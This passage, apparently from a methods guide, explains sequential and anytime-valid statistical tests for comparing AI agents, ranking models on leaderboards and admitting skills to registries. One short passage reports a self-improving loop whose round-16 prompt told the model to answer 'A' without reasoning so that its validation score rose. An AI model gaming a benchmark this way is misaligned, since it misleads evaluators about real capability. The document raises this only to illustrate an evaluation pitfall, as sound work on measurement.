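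The single block is a fallback that needs many replicates. If the new model leads by 10 points, Y − 0.5 is 0.05. Since λ must be below 1, each replicate can multiply the wealth by at most e^0.05, or about 1.05, so the wealth takes at least 60 replicates to reach 20. With 100 blocks of equal size, the first term in the formula can be 100 times as large.

On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics questions, Gao and colleagues treated each question as its own block. Two replicates were enough to decide 41 of the 45 comparisons among ten models, whereas the closest competing method with the same guarantee needed six. On ACEBench, which tests the use of software tools over several turns, BB-EDGE identified the four best models after four replicates, while the single-block version had still not identified them after 20.

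Unlike BranchCert, BB-EDGE can't stop partway through the first pass. Two replicates of GSM8K with ten models already take 26,380 answers. Its claims also apply only to the benchmark's own questions. After 20 replicates, BB-EDGE ranked one model above another on GSM8K with a lead of only 0.71 points. If two models differed on 5% of the questions, that lead would be only slightly more than one standard error when generalizing to similar questions.

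### Choosing tasks with the help of earlier models

Records from earlier models can also guide which tasks to run. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate one new model's accuracy on a fixed set of N questions. They use the answers of older models to predict the new model's probability of success, p_i, on each question. At every step, they draw a question i from the full set with probability q_i, which they can adjust as results arrive. Each result Z, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, gives the estimate

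(average of all predictions) + (Z − p_i) / (N × q_i).

The second term corrects the predictions. Dividing by q_i compensates for drawing some questions more often than others, so on average the correction equals the mean error of the predictions. The estimate therefore has the right expected value even if the predictions are poor. Poor predictions widen the confidence sequence but don't make it invalid.

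Drawing questions unevenly can delay stopping. If a question is very unlikely to be drawn, one result on it produces a huge correction, so the evaluator has to keep the bets small to prevent negative wealth. When testing an accuracy of 50%, the largest positive bet is 0.67 if all questions are equally likely, but 0.095 if the least likely question has a tenth of that equal probability. In Hsu and Shekhar's simulations, no way of choosing questions was always best, and drawing them with equal probability was often competitive.

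The method draws from the full set every time, so it can select the same question again. With equal probabilities, 250 draws from 500 questions cover only about 197 different ones. If the evaluator reruns the model on each draw, the result estimates the model's expected accuracy. If the evaluator looks up stored answers instead, the method is still valid, but only for the accuracy of those answers, and repeated draws add no information about it. BranchCert avoids this waste by never drawing a task twice.

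In theory, the method tests every possible accuracy from 0 to 1, but the experiments tested only 200 or 400 evenly spaced values. Hsu and Shekhar state that this shortcut isn't valid in general, because the true accuracy may lie between two of the values. BranchCert doesn't have this problem with pass/fail scores, because the final difference is then a whole number and BranchCert can test every possible value.

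### The same tasks in round after round

A self-improving program usually faces the same tasks in every round, so its later versions may adapt to them. BranchCert's verdicts remain valid because each round has new candidates, and therefore a new table, and the evaluator reshuffles the tasks after the candidates are final. A candidate that has only learned the answers still beats the parent on these tasks, so a verdict that it does is correct.

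The evaluator has to divide the error rate among the rounds. Wang and colleagues allow 3.0% in the first round, 0.76% in the second and 0.05% by the eighth, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Replacing tasks between rounds makes it harder for the program to adapt to them, but it also discards the scores used to make the predictions. The share of the table that BranchCert read rose from 19.4% to 24.0% when half of the tasks were new in each round, and to 27.4% when all of them were.

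Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, want to know when another round is no longer worth its cost. Their null hypothesis is that each new candidate still has an expected gain of at least ε, for example 1 percentage point. Let X be the candidate's score minus the current version's score on one validation task. Every task multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(ε − X),

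so the wealth grows once the gains dry up. A new wealth process starts in each round, because early progress would otherwise delay the response to a later standstill. The loop stops when any of these processes reaches 20.

If every round remains worthwhile, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 rounds. This guarantee is much weaker than a 5% error rate. Each process has a false alarm probability of at most 5%, but there is one process per round, so the combined bound is 20% after four rounds and reaches 100% after 20. Some of the loops in the experiments had a budget of 40 rounds.

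This guarantee still holds when every round uses the same validation tasks, because the proof doesn't require new ones. It requires that the results on different tasks be independent, given the new candidate and everything seen before, and that the expected gain averaged over these tasks be at least ε. The guarantee therefore applies only to gains on the validation tasks.

Even this guarantee means little if a program always gives the same answers. The test then can't raise a false alarm, but it also adds no information to the scores. For example, a candidate that solves one more of 200 tasks than the current version has gained 0.5 points, and that result alone disproves the claim that every round gains at least 1 point.

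When an agent's answers vary between runs, stored scores can cause the loop to stop too soon. Suppose the current version solves each of 200 tasks 80% of the time but scored 83% by luck in the round when the loop accepted it. A new candidate with a true success rate of 81% is 1 point better but appears 2 points worse on average. If the loop keeps comparing such candidates with the stored 83%, the wealth reaches 20 after about ten rounds, half the guaranteed average. If a candidate beats 83% by luck, the loop stores another inflated score, so the problem remains. Running the current version again in every round would remove this bias.

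Adaptation to the tasks can instead keep the loop running too long. In a loop on a mathematics benchmark called LiveMath, round 16 produced instructions to answer "A" without reasoning, which raised the validation score because "A" was often the correct option. The stopping rule had already triggered at round 8, but only because the score had stopped improving. If the same instructions had appeared in round 2, the rule would have counted the higher score as progress.

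The rule still worked well in several of the loops Yin and colleagues tested. On the question-answering benchmark SearchQA, it stopped after 4 of 40 rounds and returned a version that answered 82.4% of unseen questions correctly, compared with 82.0% for the version the full loop chose. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.1 to 2.0 points. On a benchmark of office documents with only 172 test questions, the interval ran from −8.7 to 6.4 points, which is too wide to rule out a serious loss.

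If every round used new validation tasks, the expected gain would describe the task population, but 40 rounds with 200 tasks each would take 8,000 tasks. Setting aside tasks that the loop never sees and using them once at the end needs fewer tasks. Wang and colleagues did this with 500 new mathematics problems for each of their six loops. The final prompts scored 4.9 points higher than the original ones on average, with a standard error of 1.9 points. One loop gained 13.8 points, and the other five gained about 3 on average.

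## How are many agents and resubmissions tested at once?

A leaderboard of ten agents allows 45 pairwise comparisons, and a skill registry may test hundreds of skills. Each additional test adds another chance of a false positive, as does each repeated look at one comparison.

Comparisons on a leaderboard are not independent, because all the agents attempt the same tasks and each of the ten agents takes part in nine comparisons. If agent A scores high by chance, its lead over all nine rivals is overstated. Even if the scores of agents A, B and C vary independently and by the same amount, A's lead over B has a correlation of 0.5 with A's lead over C, since both contain A's score, and −0.5 with B's lead over C. Shared tasks add more dependence, whose strength is not known in advance, so a correction for many comparisons should work under any dependence.

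### Any false claim, or the share of false claims

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of making at least one false claim. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false claims among all claims, with the share counted as zero when no claims are made. An evaluator who makes 40 claims, two of them false, has committed a family-wise error, but the share of false claims is 5%. A leaderboard probably needs the stricter family-wise target, because one false claim can put the wrong agent first. In a registry that admits hundreds of skills, a few useless ones may be acceptable.

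The false discovery rate is an average over many evaluations. Suppose five new agents are identical copies, no better than the old agent, and their results always agree. A procedure with a false discovery rate of 5% could make no claims in 95% of evaluations and five false claims in the other 5%.

### Five new agents and one old one

In this example, five new agents run on the same tasks as an old one. For each new agent, the evaluator has one e-value that tests the null hypothesis that the new agent is no better than the old one. The evaluator wants an error rate of 5%.

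| New agent | E-value | Bonferroni (at least 100) | e-Holm (at least 46) | e-BH (at least 33.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | – | better | better |
| 2 | 50 | – | better | better |
| 3 | 35 | – | – | better |
| 4 | 12 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 2 | – | – | – |

The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies the usual threshold of 20 by the number of hypotheses, which controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence. With e-values, the number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the threshold, because wealth grows exponentially when an agent really is better. Comparing every pair of ten agents in both directions gives 90 hypotheses and a threshold of 90 × 20 = 1,800, which takes about 2.5 times as many tasks to reach as 20.

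*e-Holm*, which Vovk and Wang proposed, controls the same error rate with a lower threshold. The threshold is 20 plus the shortfall of every e-value below 20. Here the shortfalls are 8 for agent 4 and 18 for agent 5, so the threshold is 46. If an agent passes, every group of agents that includes it has an average e-value of at least 20. When the passing agent's null hypothesis is true, one of these groups consists of all the agents whose null hypotheses are true. e-Holm can therefore make a false claim only if that group's average reaches 20. This happens at most 5% of the time, because the average is itself an e-value, however the individual e-values depend on each other.

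*e-BH* controls the false discovery rate. It finds the largest k for which the kth largest of the K e-values is at least K/(αk), which is 100/k in the example. The third e-value, 35, passes its threshold of 33.3, but the fourth, 12, is below 25, so e-BH selects the top three agents as better.

The proof uses the fact that if e-BH makes R claims, each has an e-value e of at least K/(αR). Each false claim therefore adds 1/R, which is at most αe/K, to the share of false claims. Summing these bounds over the true null hypotheses, of which there are at most K, gives an expected share of at most α. Dependence between the e-values doesn't matter, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

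The older Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applies the same rule to p-values, but it guarantees control of the false discovery rate only under independence or a certain kind of positive dependence. Pairwise comparisons generally violate this condition because some of them are negatively correlated. According to *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020), the false discovery rate under arbitrary dependence can exceed its target by a factor of up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For 45 comparisons with a 5% target, the actual rate could reach 22%. e-BH avoids this risk but has less power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH's false discovery rate is often far below the target in practice.

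### Ranking all the agents at once

*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives every model a set of possible ranks and updates it after each task. The probability that any model's true rank ever falls outside its set is at most 5%. Ranks are based on mean score, either on a fixed benchmark or over a task population. On a fixed benchmark, every model attempts the tasks in the same random order, and the bets account for the tasks already seen, as BranchCert's do.

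The method tracks a separate wealth for each claim that one model is better than another. It also lists every possible ordering of the models, including ties. If an ordering is correct, the claims that contradict it are false, so their wealths should stay small. The method discards an ordering once the average wealth of the claims that contradict it reaches 20.

With three agents, there are 13 orderings. Suppose the wealth is 90 for "A is better than B", 100 for "A is better than C", 10 for "B is better than C", and close to zero for the three opposite claims. The ordering B, A, C contradicts "A is better than B" and two of the claims with wealth close to zero. The average wealth of these three claims is about 90/3 = 30, so the method discards the ordering. Three orderings remain, all with A first. The evaluator can therefore report that A is first and that B and C are each second or third.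 A Bonferroni correction would require a wealth of 120 for each claim, so it would support none of them.

In simulations with six equally good models and 200 looks at the results, two kinds of ordinary rank interval produced a false claim in 30% to 51% of evaluations, compared with 1.6% for this method. Both ordinary kinds were valid when computed only once. This method's error rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.0% whether the models' results were independent, positively correlated or partly negatively correlated.

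Khosravi and Huo also replayed the recorded answers of 395 language models. A model could drop out as soon as the method had determined whether it belonged in the top three. On MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, determining this for all 395 models took 6.2% of the full evaluation. Most of them were far below the top three, though, and for the 20 best models alone, it took 31%. Halfway through MMLU, the method had established half of the true differences among these 20, but on ARC-Challenge, with only 1,172 questions, it had established almost none.

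These were question-answering models with one recorded score per question. For agents whose results vary between runs, such a ranking on a fixed benchmark would describe only the one table of runs it used, as BranchCert's verdicts do. The rank sets also require the evaluator to name all the models in advance. Listing every ordering is practical only up to about eight models, which have 545,835 orderings, so larger leaderboards need integer programming or a slightly weaker shortcut. BB-EDGE, by Gao and colleagues, is another anytime-valid method for leaderboards.

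SERPANT, the method in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026), ranks models by having people pick the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. It chooses each pair of models in a tournament-like way, focusing on those that are hardest to separate. It controls the family-wise error rate at every moment, so the evaluator can stop collecting judgments once the ranking is clear enough. It can also look for only the top few models.

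According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT applies a Bonferroni correction to the wealths and assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one distribution. Once it has established that A beats B and B beats C, it infers that A beats C. This inference holds for mean scores but can fail for preferences, because people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Khosravi and Huo applied SERPANT's correction to their own simulated wealths. After 500 tasks, it detected about 7% fewer true differences than testing whole orderings did. After 4,000 tasks, it detected at most 3% fewer, so the choice of correction matters little in a long evaluation. The comparison leaves out how SERPANT chooses pairs, which could matter more.

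### Why stopping at 20 is too early for e-BH

A registry might test 20 skills, stop each test when its wealth reaches 20, and then apply e-BH. Chettupalli and Dingari show that this plan rarely admits any skills. To admit k of the 20 skills, e-BH requires the kth largest e-value to be at least 400/k. With λ = 0.5, a wealth that has just passed 20 is still below 25, so at least 17 skills would have to reach 20 before e-BH could admit any. Even with the largest possible bet, at least 11 would have to.

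The simulated registries tested 200 skills in groups of 20, with 80% of the skills useless and a target false discovery rate of 5%.

| Rule | False discovery rate | Useful skills admitted | Average variants per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit at a wealth of 20 | 10.1% | 95% | 317 |
| Stop at 20, then apply e-BH | 0% | 0% | 317 |
| Stop at 400, then apply e-BH | 0.6% | 88% | 345 |
| No early admission, then apply e-BH | 0.0% | 89% | 421 |

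The rule in the first row admits only about 2.7% of useless skills. But useless skills outnumber useful ones four to one, so they make up a tenth of the skills it admits.

Another solution, *stopped e-BH*, applies e-BH to the current wealths after every update and lets them keep growing past 20. In a separate simulation, it admitted 91% of useful skills with a false discovery rate of 1.7% and an average of 338 variants.

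*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives the condition for the e-BH procedure's guarantee. Each wealth must be an e-process for stopping rules that use the results of all the tests, because the decision to stop now depends on all of them. Independent tests satisfy this condition, and so do many dependent ones. Results on the same task may depend on each other in any way, as long as earlier results from any of the tests carry no information about the next ones beyond what is already known about the task.

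Their counterexample has two streams of fair coin tosses, and the second stream shows each toss of the first one step early. A gambler bets on heads in the first stream, staking half their wealth each time. The gambler always makes the first bet but makes a second only if the other stream shows that it will win. The average final wealth is 1.25 instead of 1.

Information can also leak between comparisons when several new agents share an old agent's runs. If one comparison is ten tasks ahead, it may reveal that the old agent failed the slower comparison's next task, so the slower comparison can only tie or gain on that task. The evaluator can prevent this leak by updating all the wealths together, one task at a time. If the tests have to run at different speeds, the evaluator can instead shrink each wealth to √M − 1, as described earlier, where M is its highest value so far.

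### Skills that arrive one at a time

A registry that decides on each skill as it arrives can't wait for a group to fill up. *e-LOND*, from *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023), gives test number t the error rate

α_t = α × γ_t × (1 + number of earlier admissions),

where the shares γ_t add up to at most 1. The test admits the skill if its wealth reaches 1/α_t. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α under any dependence between valid e-values. For tests that run one after another, each e-value must also be valid given the registry's history when the test starts.

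Chettupalli and Dingari make γ_t proportional to t^−1.6. The first test then needs a wealth of 46, and the tenth needs about 1,820 if the registry has admitted nothing, or 455 if it has admitted three skills. In their simulated registries of 200 skills, e-LOND admitted 82% of the useful ones, with a false discovery rate of 0.1% and 356 variants per test. Admissions lower the wealth that later tests need, which partly offsets the decline in γ_t. Over 2,000 tests, the share of useful skills admitted fell only from 82% in the first tenth to 77% in the last.

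With little data, however, e-LOND admits very few skills. SkillsBench, a public benchmark, has 18 paired results for each of 87 skills. Separate betting tests at the 5% level admitted 17 skills, e-BH admitted 10, and e-LOND admitted an average of 2.4 over random orders of arrival. Ordinary t-tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure admitted 21. Most of those 21 probably help, since skills that this procedure selected on half the data raised scores by an average of 57 points on the other half. But this procedure can be applied only after the whole benchmark is finished.

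### Submitting a skill until it passes

An author whose skill fails can change a few words and submit it again. Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't prevent this, because every submission gets a new test. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, a useless skill passed at least one betting test within five attempts 12.7% of the time, and within 20 attempts 42.4%. When the registry instead repeatedly checked an ordinary 95% interval, the skill passed within 20 attempts 98.1% of the time.

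They give all versions of a skill a single 5% error budget and divide it among the attempts, again in proportion to k^−1.6 for attempt k.

| Attempt | Share of the 5% budget | Error rate | Wealth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.7% | 2.19% | 46 |
| 2 | 14.4% | 0.72% | 139 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 0.38% | 265 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.055% | 1,820 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.018% | 5,520 |

The error rates add up to at most 5%, no matter how often the author tries or what they learn from earlier failures. With this schedule, the useless skill passed within 20 attempts 2.4% of the time. If the registry also uses e-LOND, each test runs at the stricter of the two error rates.

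An honest author may also need several attempts, and the later ones take longer. For a typical helpful skill on SkillsBench, a test at the full 5% error rate would take about 49 variants. The reduced error rates raise this to about 63 variants for the first attempt, 81 for the second and 124 for the tenth.

The best way to divide the budget depends on how many attempts honest authors usually need. Chettupalli and Dingari prove that the average number of added variants is lowest, up to a small constant, when each attempt's share of the budget equals the probability that an honest author first submits a helpful version on that attempt. If each new version has a one-in-three chance of being helpful, authors need three attempts on average, and the best schedule adds about 31 variants, compared with about 35 for the one in the table. In a registry that has already run 50 tests with e-LOND, the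 choice of schedule changes the number of variants needed by less than 0.5%, because e-LOND's error rate is nearly always the stricter one.

The registry has to detect resubmissions, and it can try to do this by comparing authors, task types and the text of the skills. An author who returns under a new name with a rewritten skill gets a new budget. Every test that starts must also use up its share of the budget, or an author could abandon a test that is going badly and try again at the same error rate.

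The guarantee also assumes that each attempt is tested on new hidden variants. If a developer can adapt an agent to a public benchmark between attempts, dividing the error budget doesn't control the error rate for claims about new tasks.

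## Do sequential tests save enough runs to be worth using?

Stopping early saves runs when one agent is far better than the other. But with the same number of tasks, an anytime-valid test is less likely than an ordinary one to detect a difference, because it must limit false positives at every point where the evaluator might stop. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports a simulation with a sample of about 500 in which the ordinary test detects the effect 90% of the time and a typical anytime-valid test (an e-process) 44%. Existing anytime-valid tests often need nearly twice the sample to match the power of an ordinary test.

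Those figures assume that the evaluator must stop at the planned sample size. In an example from *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), an ordinary test needs 2,676 observations for 95% power. A sequential test checked only at that point has 73% power. If the evaluator may stop earlier or continue longer, the same sequential test eventually detects any real effect and needs fewer observations on average.

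### Helpful skills save runs and useless ones cost more

Chettupalli and Dingari compared the tests more fairly by tuning each one to the same power. The table shows the average number of task variants each test used to judge a skill. Each variant was run once with the skill and once without it.

| Improvement to detect | Power | Fixed test | Betting test, helpful skill | Betting test, useless skill |
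|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80% | 137 | 148 | 227 |
| 10 points | 95% | 239 | 167 | 313 |
| 16.6 points | 80% | 55 | 57 | 97 |
| 16.6 points | 95% | 96 | 64 | 147 |

At 80% power, the betting test never saves any variants. At 95%, the fixed test must always run enough variants to allow for unlucky samples, while the betting test runs the extra ones only when the sample is unlucky. On average, the betting test uses 72 fewer variants on a skill that helps by 10 points but 74 more on a useless one, so a registry saves variants overall only if at least half of the submitted skills help. The actual share may be lower, since 92 of 98 skills on SWE-Skills-Bench, a public benchmark, had no significant effect. If 94% of submissions were useless and the rest helped by 10 points, the betting test would average 304 variants and the fixed test 239.

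Where it applies, the SPRT for pass/fail scores needed fewer variants than the fixed test in every row of the table, even for useless skills. At 95% power to detect a 10-point improvement, it needed 124 variants for a helpful skill and 141 for a useless one. In addition to the restrictions described earlier, it can't test for a minimum required improvement.

The betting test has a clearer advantage when nobody knows how large the improvement will be. If a skill helps by 16.6 points, a fixed test planned for 10 points still takes 137 variants, whereas the betting test stops after 68 on average. But the betting test does badly when the improvement only just exceeds what the registry requires. If a skill has to help by more than 5 points and actually helps by 10, a fixed test with 545 variants detects this 81% of the time. The betting test, with a limit of 600 variants, used 447 on average and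 detected it 44% of the time.

Early stopping also makes the estimate of the improvement less accurate, even when the test is valid. Skills that truly helped by 5 points appeared to help by about 8 when the test admitted them. Continuing to run the benchmark after admission corrects much of this exaggeration, but uses up the runs that early stopping had saved.

### Why one poker study saved a factor of 74 or 1.37

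Li and colleagues report both the largest saving in runs and one of the smallest, using the same 71,439 poker hands. Each hand has a raw result and a result corrected for luck by a method called AIVAT.

AIVAT corrects the score for luck wherever the probabilities are known, which covers the cards and the agent's own randomized moves. Suppose a position is worth 10 big blinds (the basic compulsory bet) on average over all the cards that could come next, and the actual card lowers its value to −20. AIVAT then adds 30 big blinds to the score. It subtracts after good luck in the same way, so the corrections average zero and the expected score stays the same. In these data, the corrections reduced the variance by a median factor of 54.

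The evaluation stops when the interval around the agent's average winnings narrows to ±1 big blind per hand. Raw results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected ones with an asymptotic confidence sequence, but 1.37 times as many with an exact one.

The asymptotic version estimates the noise from the hands seen so far, so it narrows quickly when the corrected results vary little. Its guarantee is only approximate but improves as data accumulate. The exact version also has to allow for losses that have not happened yet, and a player can lose up to 200 big blinds, the starting stack, in a single hand. An agent that loses 200 big blinds in one hand out of 200 on average, and breaks even on all other hands, has a true average of −1 big blind per hand. It would still have a 5% chance of playing 598 hands without such a loss.

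Li and colleagues prove that half the width of their exact interval after t hands is at least

4B × log(2/α) / t,

where B is the largest possible win or loss. With B = 200 and α = 0.05, the interval can't reach ±1 before about 2,950 hands, however little the results vary. (Part of this floor comes from a cap on the size of the bets.) Removing luck doesn't lower the floor, and raw results took only about a third longer than corrected ones.

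Neither ratio reliably measures what an evaluator would save. The corrected results can in principle exceed 200 big blinds, so the exact sequence's ratio of 1.37 is only descriptive. The asymptotic sequence exceeded its 5% error rate, with a false positive rate that averaged 7.1% over raw and corrected results and 12.4% for corrected results alone. On the simulated leaderboard where an ordinary interval made false claims for 61% of entries, the asymptotic sequence made them for 10.4%. It found a real effect of 0.2 big blinds in every entry, after a median of 173 hands. At $0.07 to $0.30 per hand, that costs between $12 and $52, compared with roughly $200 to $900 for the 2,950 hands. An evaluator might reasonably use the asymptotic sequence for screening, but not for a claim that depends on the 5% error rate.

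Correcting for luck can even increase the number of hands the exact method requires. In Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker, nobody can win or lose more than 13 chips in a hand, but a corrected result can be as large as 117. For an interval of ±0.5 chips, this wider range raises the minimum from 384 hands to 3,453.

This problem affects agent benchmarks less because their scores have a narrow range. For paired differences between −1 and 1, the floor for an interval of ±5 points is 295 tasks. Even an ordinary interval computed once needs 277 tasks if the differences have a variance of 0.18, as in the earlier pairing example.

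### Partial credit and predicted scores

In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of robot policies, the programs that control a robot's movements. They used a betting test that adjusts the size of its bets as results come in. They replayed recorded trials of ten household and workshop tasks, such as putting away fruit. One policy was trained in advance on many tasks, and the other was trained from scratch on the task being tested.

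| Scores | Runs used in simulation (2,000 planned) | Runs used on hardware (500 planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 1,488 | 388 |
| Partial credit | 598 | 286 |

The test saved 22% to 26% of the runs when it used pass/fail scores and 43% to 70% when it used partial credit, which records how many steps of a task the robot completed. For one fruit task, it needed 10 runs per policy with partial credit and 46 with pass/fail scores. Of the ten tasks, the test never reached a decision on six when it used pass/fail scores and on two when it used partial credit.

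These savings are relative to budgets of 200 or 50 runs per policy and task, which were not based on a power calculation. A test with a fixed sample size chosen to detect the true differences between policies might have saved many of the same runs. Giving partial credit also changes what the test measures. A robot that completes 90% of every task but finishes none would score higher than one that finishes half of its tasks and makes no progress on the rest.

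Zhou, Ye and colleagues report a saving of 54% to 62% in *CELEUS* (2026). Like Hsu and Shekhar's method, their method estimates a model's score on a fixed pool of questions by correcting predictions as real scores arrive. It draws questions without replacement, favoring those whose results are hard to predict. Using predictions from small language models cut the number of scored answers by a further 10% to 23% when the model being evaluated was much larger.

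The method reduces the number of answers that need scoring but not the number of runs, because it first runs the model on the whole pool. That helps when people have to grade each answer. It would save almost nothing on a coding benchmark, where running the agent costs far more than checking its output automatically.

*CELEUS* also gives an interval for new questions, which adds a margin for the choice of the pool. With scores from 0 to 1, N questions and an error rate α₂ set aside for this step, the margin is

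√(log(2/α₂) / (2N)).

For 500 questions and α₂ = 0.025, the margin is 6.6 percentage points on either side, and scoring more of the 500 doesn't reduce it. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take 10,000 questions.

### When the data run out first

Early stopping saves nothing if the benchmark ends before the test reaches its threshold. Chettupalli and Dingari resampled results from SkillsBench to estimate how many variants it would take to certify a typical helpful skill. The median was 56 for a separate test of each skill and 135 with a Bonferroni correction for all 87 skills, but the benchmark provides 18.

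Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 31 to 75 and 62 to 178. The 18 results for a skill come from 18 combinations of model and harness on one task, and the data don't show whether new variants would behave similarly. The calculation also covers only skills that appeared to help, and selecting them this way makes them look better than they are. When Chettupalli and Dingari selected skills on half of the combinations, the median with the correction was 75 variants on that half and 109 on the other.

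SWE-Skills-Bench has even less data, with ten paired results for each combination of skill and agent. The betting test admitted none of the 392 combinations, and its wealth never rose above 7.6. Ordinary tests did no better after a correction for multiple testing. On SkillsBench, by contrast, ordinary tests at the end of the benchmark certified far more skills than e-LOND did, so sequential testing caused much of the loss there.

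Having too few tasks that distinguish the methods being compared can be harder to notice than having too few tasks overall. In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Gao tested ways of using a language model under a time limit, such as answering at once, sampling several answers or abstaining when unsure. An answer counted only if it was correct and on time. The leading method changed with the task and the deadline, but no comparison reached the e-value threshold of 20. The largest e-value was 3.675, from a comparison on 120 prompts, only three of which gave different results for the two methods. A Bonferroni correction for the whole study would have raised the threshold to 1,440.

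A fixed test would not have found a significant difference in this comparison either. Even if all three prompts favored the same method, the one-sided p-value would be 1/8. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least five such prompts, and at this rate, getting five would take about 200 prompts in total.

### The case for a fixed sample

If a benchmark has a few hundred tasks and the evaluator intends to run them all anyway, a sequential test is unlikely to improve on a paired test at the end. The paired test makes full use of the data, and anyone can check it with standard software. Running all the tasks in parallel is also faster than waiting for results one after another.

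The evaluator does need to know beforehand whether the benchmark is large enough. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of tasks:

N* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ_D / δ)².

Here σ_D is the standard deviation of the paired differences and δ is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. Suppose one model succeeds on 65% of questions and the other on 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results. The variance of the differences is then 0.327, and the formula gives 1,028 questions.

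The required sample size is easy to miscalculate. Three of the five formulas and calculators that Kotawala tried give a sample size of 515 if the user applies a common shortcut to allow for pairing. A study of that size would have about 51% power.

The fixed test's weakness is that the evaluator has to choose δ. If δ is too small, they do unnecessary runs, and if it is too large, the test probably misses the difference.

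One compromise is a group-sequential design, which allows a few planned looks, as described earlier. Another is the test in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, which uses the data so far to predict the fixed test's likely result. In the example at the start of this section, it had a power of 91% with a maximum of 510 observations, about 2% more than the fixed test used. Much of the usual loss of efficiency from anytime validity therefore seems to come from allowing the test to continue without limit, which an evaluator with a finite benchmark can't do anyway.

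### Stopping when a Bayesian estimate is precise

Bayesian statistics starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution describing the analyst's beliefs before seeing the data, and updates it as results arrive. The updated distribution yields a *credible interval*, which contains the true value with a stated probability if the prior and the model are right. Pilditch's method stops when this interval is narrow enough. If an evaluator wants a score rather than a yes-or-no answer, this rule is more suitable than a test. It also concentrates runs where the uncertainty is greatest.

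Bayesians go further and argue that the reason for stopping never matters. Pilditch cites the *stopping rule principle*, which says that the conclusion depends only on the prior and on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) states this for the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data under the alternative, averaged over a prior, divided by their probability under the null hypothesis. Seven successes and one failure gave different p-values under the two stopping plans above, but the Bayes factor is 3.6 under both plans if the alternative spreads its prior evenly over all success rates and the null hypothesis is a rate of 50%.

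Frequentists reply by pointing to error rates. With a flat prior and normally distributed data, a 95% credible interval for a mean is the same as a 95% confidence interval, so an evaluator who keeps adding runs until the interval excludes zero will eventually find a difference between two equal agents. A Bayesian can answer that a flat prior gives no weight to a difference of exactly zero, so anyone who takes that possibility seriously should have used another prior. The interval's 95% guarantee holds on average over the prior, whereas frequentists want it to hold for every true difference, including zero.

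The two sides agree when the null hypothesis is a single success rate, because the Bayes factor is then an e-value and the usual threshold of 1/α is valid under any stopping rule. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) points out that this is true of only some Bayes factors. When the null hypothesis covers many possible values, *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) shows that the guarantee generally holds only on average over the prior on those values.

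Pilditch acknowledges that the method guarantees the width of an interval but not how often it contains the true score. In a simulation where tasks differed moderately in difficulty, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value about 80% of the time.

None of these approaches removes the need for an assumption about tasks.

| Method | What it assumes about the tasks |
|---|---|
| Fixed paired test | They are independent draws from a population, and their number doesn't depend on the results |
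| Betting test | Whatever the earlier results, the next expected score is at most the null value |
| Bayesian interval | Their order carries no information, and the model describes correctly how difficulty varies |

A Bayesian analysis can also make the error of counting repeated runs as separate tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in all five runs on each of three tasks. A model that treats the 15 runs as independent gives a Bayes factor of 2¹⁵/16 = 2,048 against a success rate of 50%. A model in which the agent either always or never solves a task gives 2³/4 = 2. The choice of model changes the Bayes factor a thousandfold, while the stopping rule doesn't affect it under either model. Pilditch's software avoids treating all runs as independent by estimating how much tasks differ, but the estimate is rough when there are few tasks.

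### How many published rankings are settled?

Kotawala applied the sample-size formula to two sets of published results. The first set has 40 pairs, from five language models on four Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks. The second has the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Kotawala calls a pair unresolved if the benchmark has fewer questions than the formula requires for the observed gap.

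| Method | Open LLM Leaderboard, unresolved | MMLU-Pro neighbors, unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | 11 of 40 | 4 of 9 |
| Anytime-valid test | 14 of 40 | 5 of 9 |
| Fixed test, questions grouped by subject | – | 6 of 9 |

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the fixed test resolved every pair of models more than 5 points apart and none within 2 points. A pair is unresolved if a benchmark of the same size would detect a gap like the observed one less than 80% of the time. The anytime-valid test required about 2.15 times as many questions on MMLU-Pro, which changed the verdict for only one pair there. That pair had a fixed-sample p-value of 0.00006, so a difference can be statistically significant and still count as unresolved.

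Grouping the questions by subject affected the number of questions needed more than sequential testing did. The fourth-ranked model led the fifth by 6.6 points, and 432 independent questions would be enough to detect that difference. But the lead was concentrated in certain subjects, and correcting for this clustering raised the requirement to 13,621 questions.

An analysis of 26 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks and at least five runs of each, similarly found no significant difference within 24 of the 25 pairs of agents with adjacent ranks. It resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's runs together. Treating the runs as independent would have made the confidence intervals half as wide. Adjacent agents in a ranking of 26 are bound to have close scores, though, and the analysis did find significant differences in 77% of all 325 pairs.

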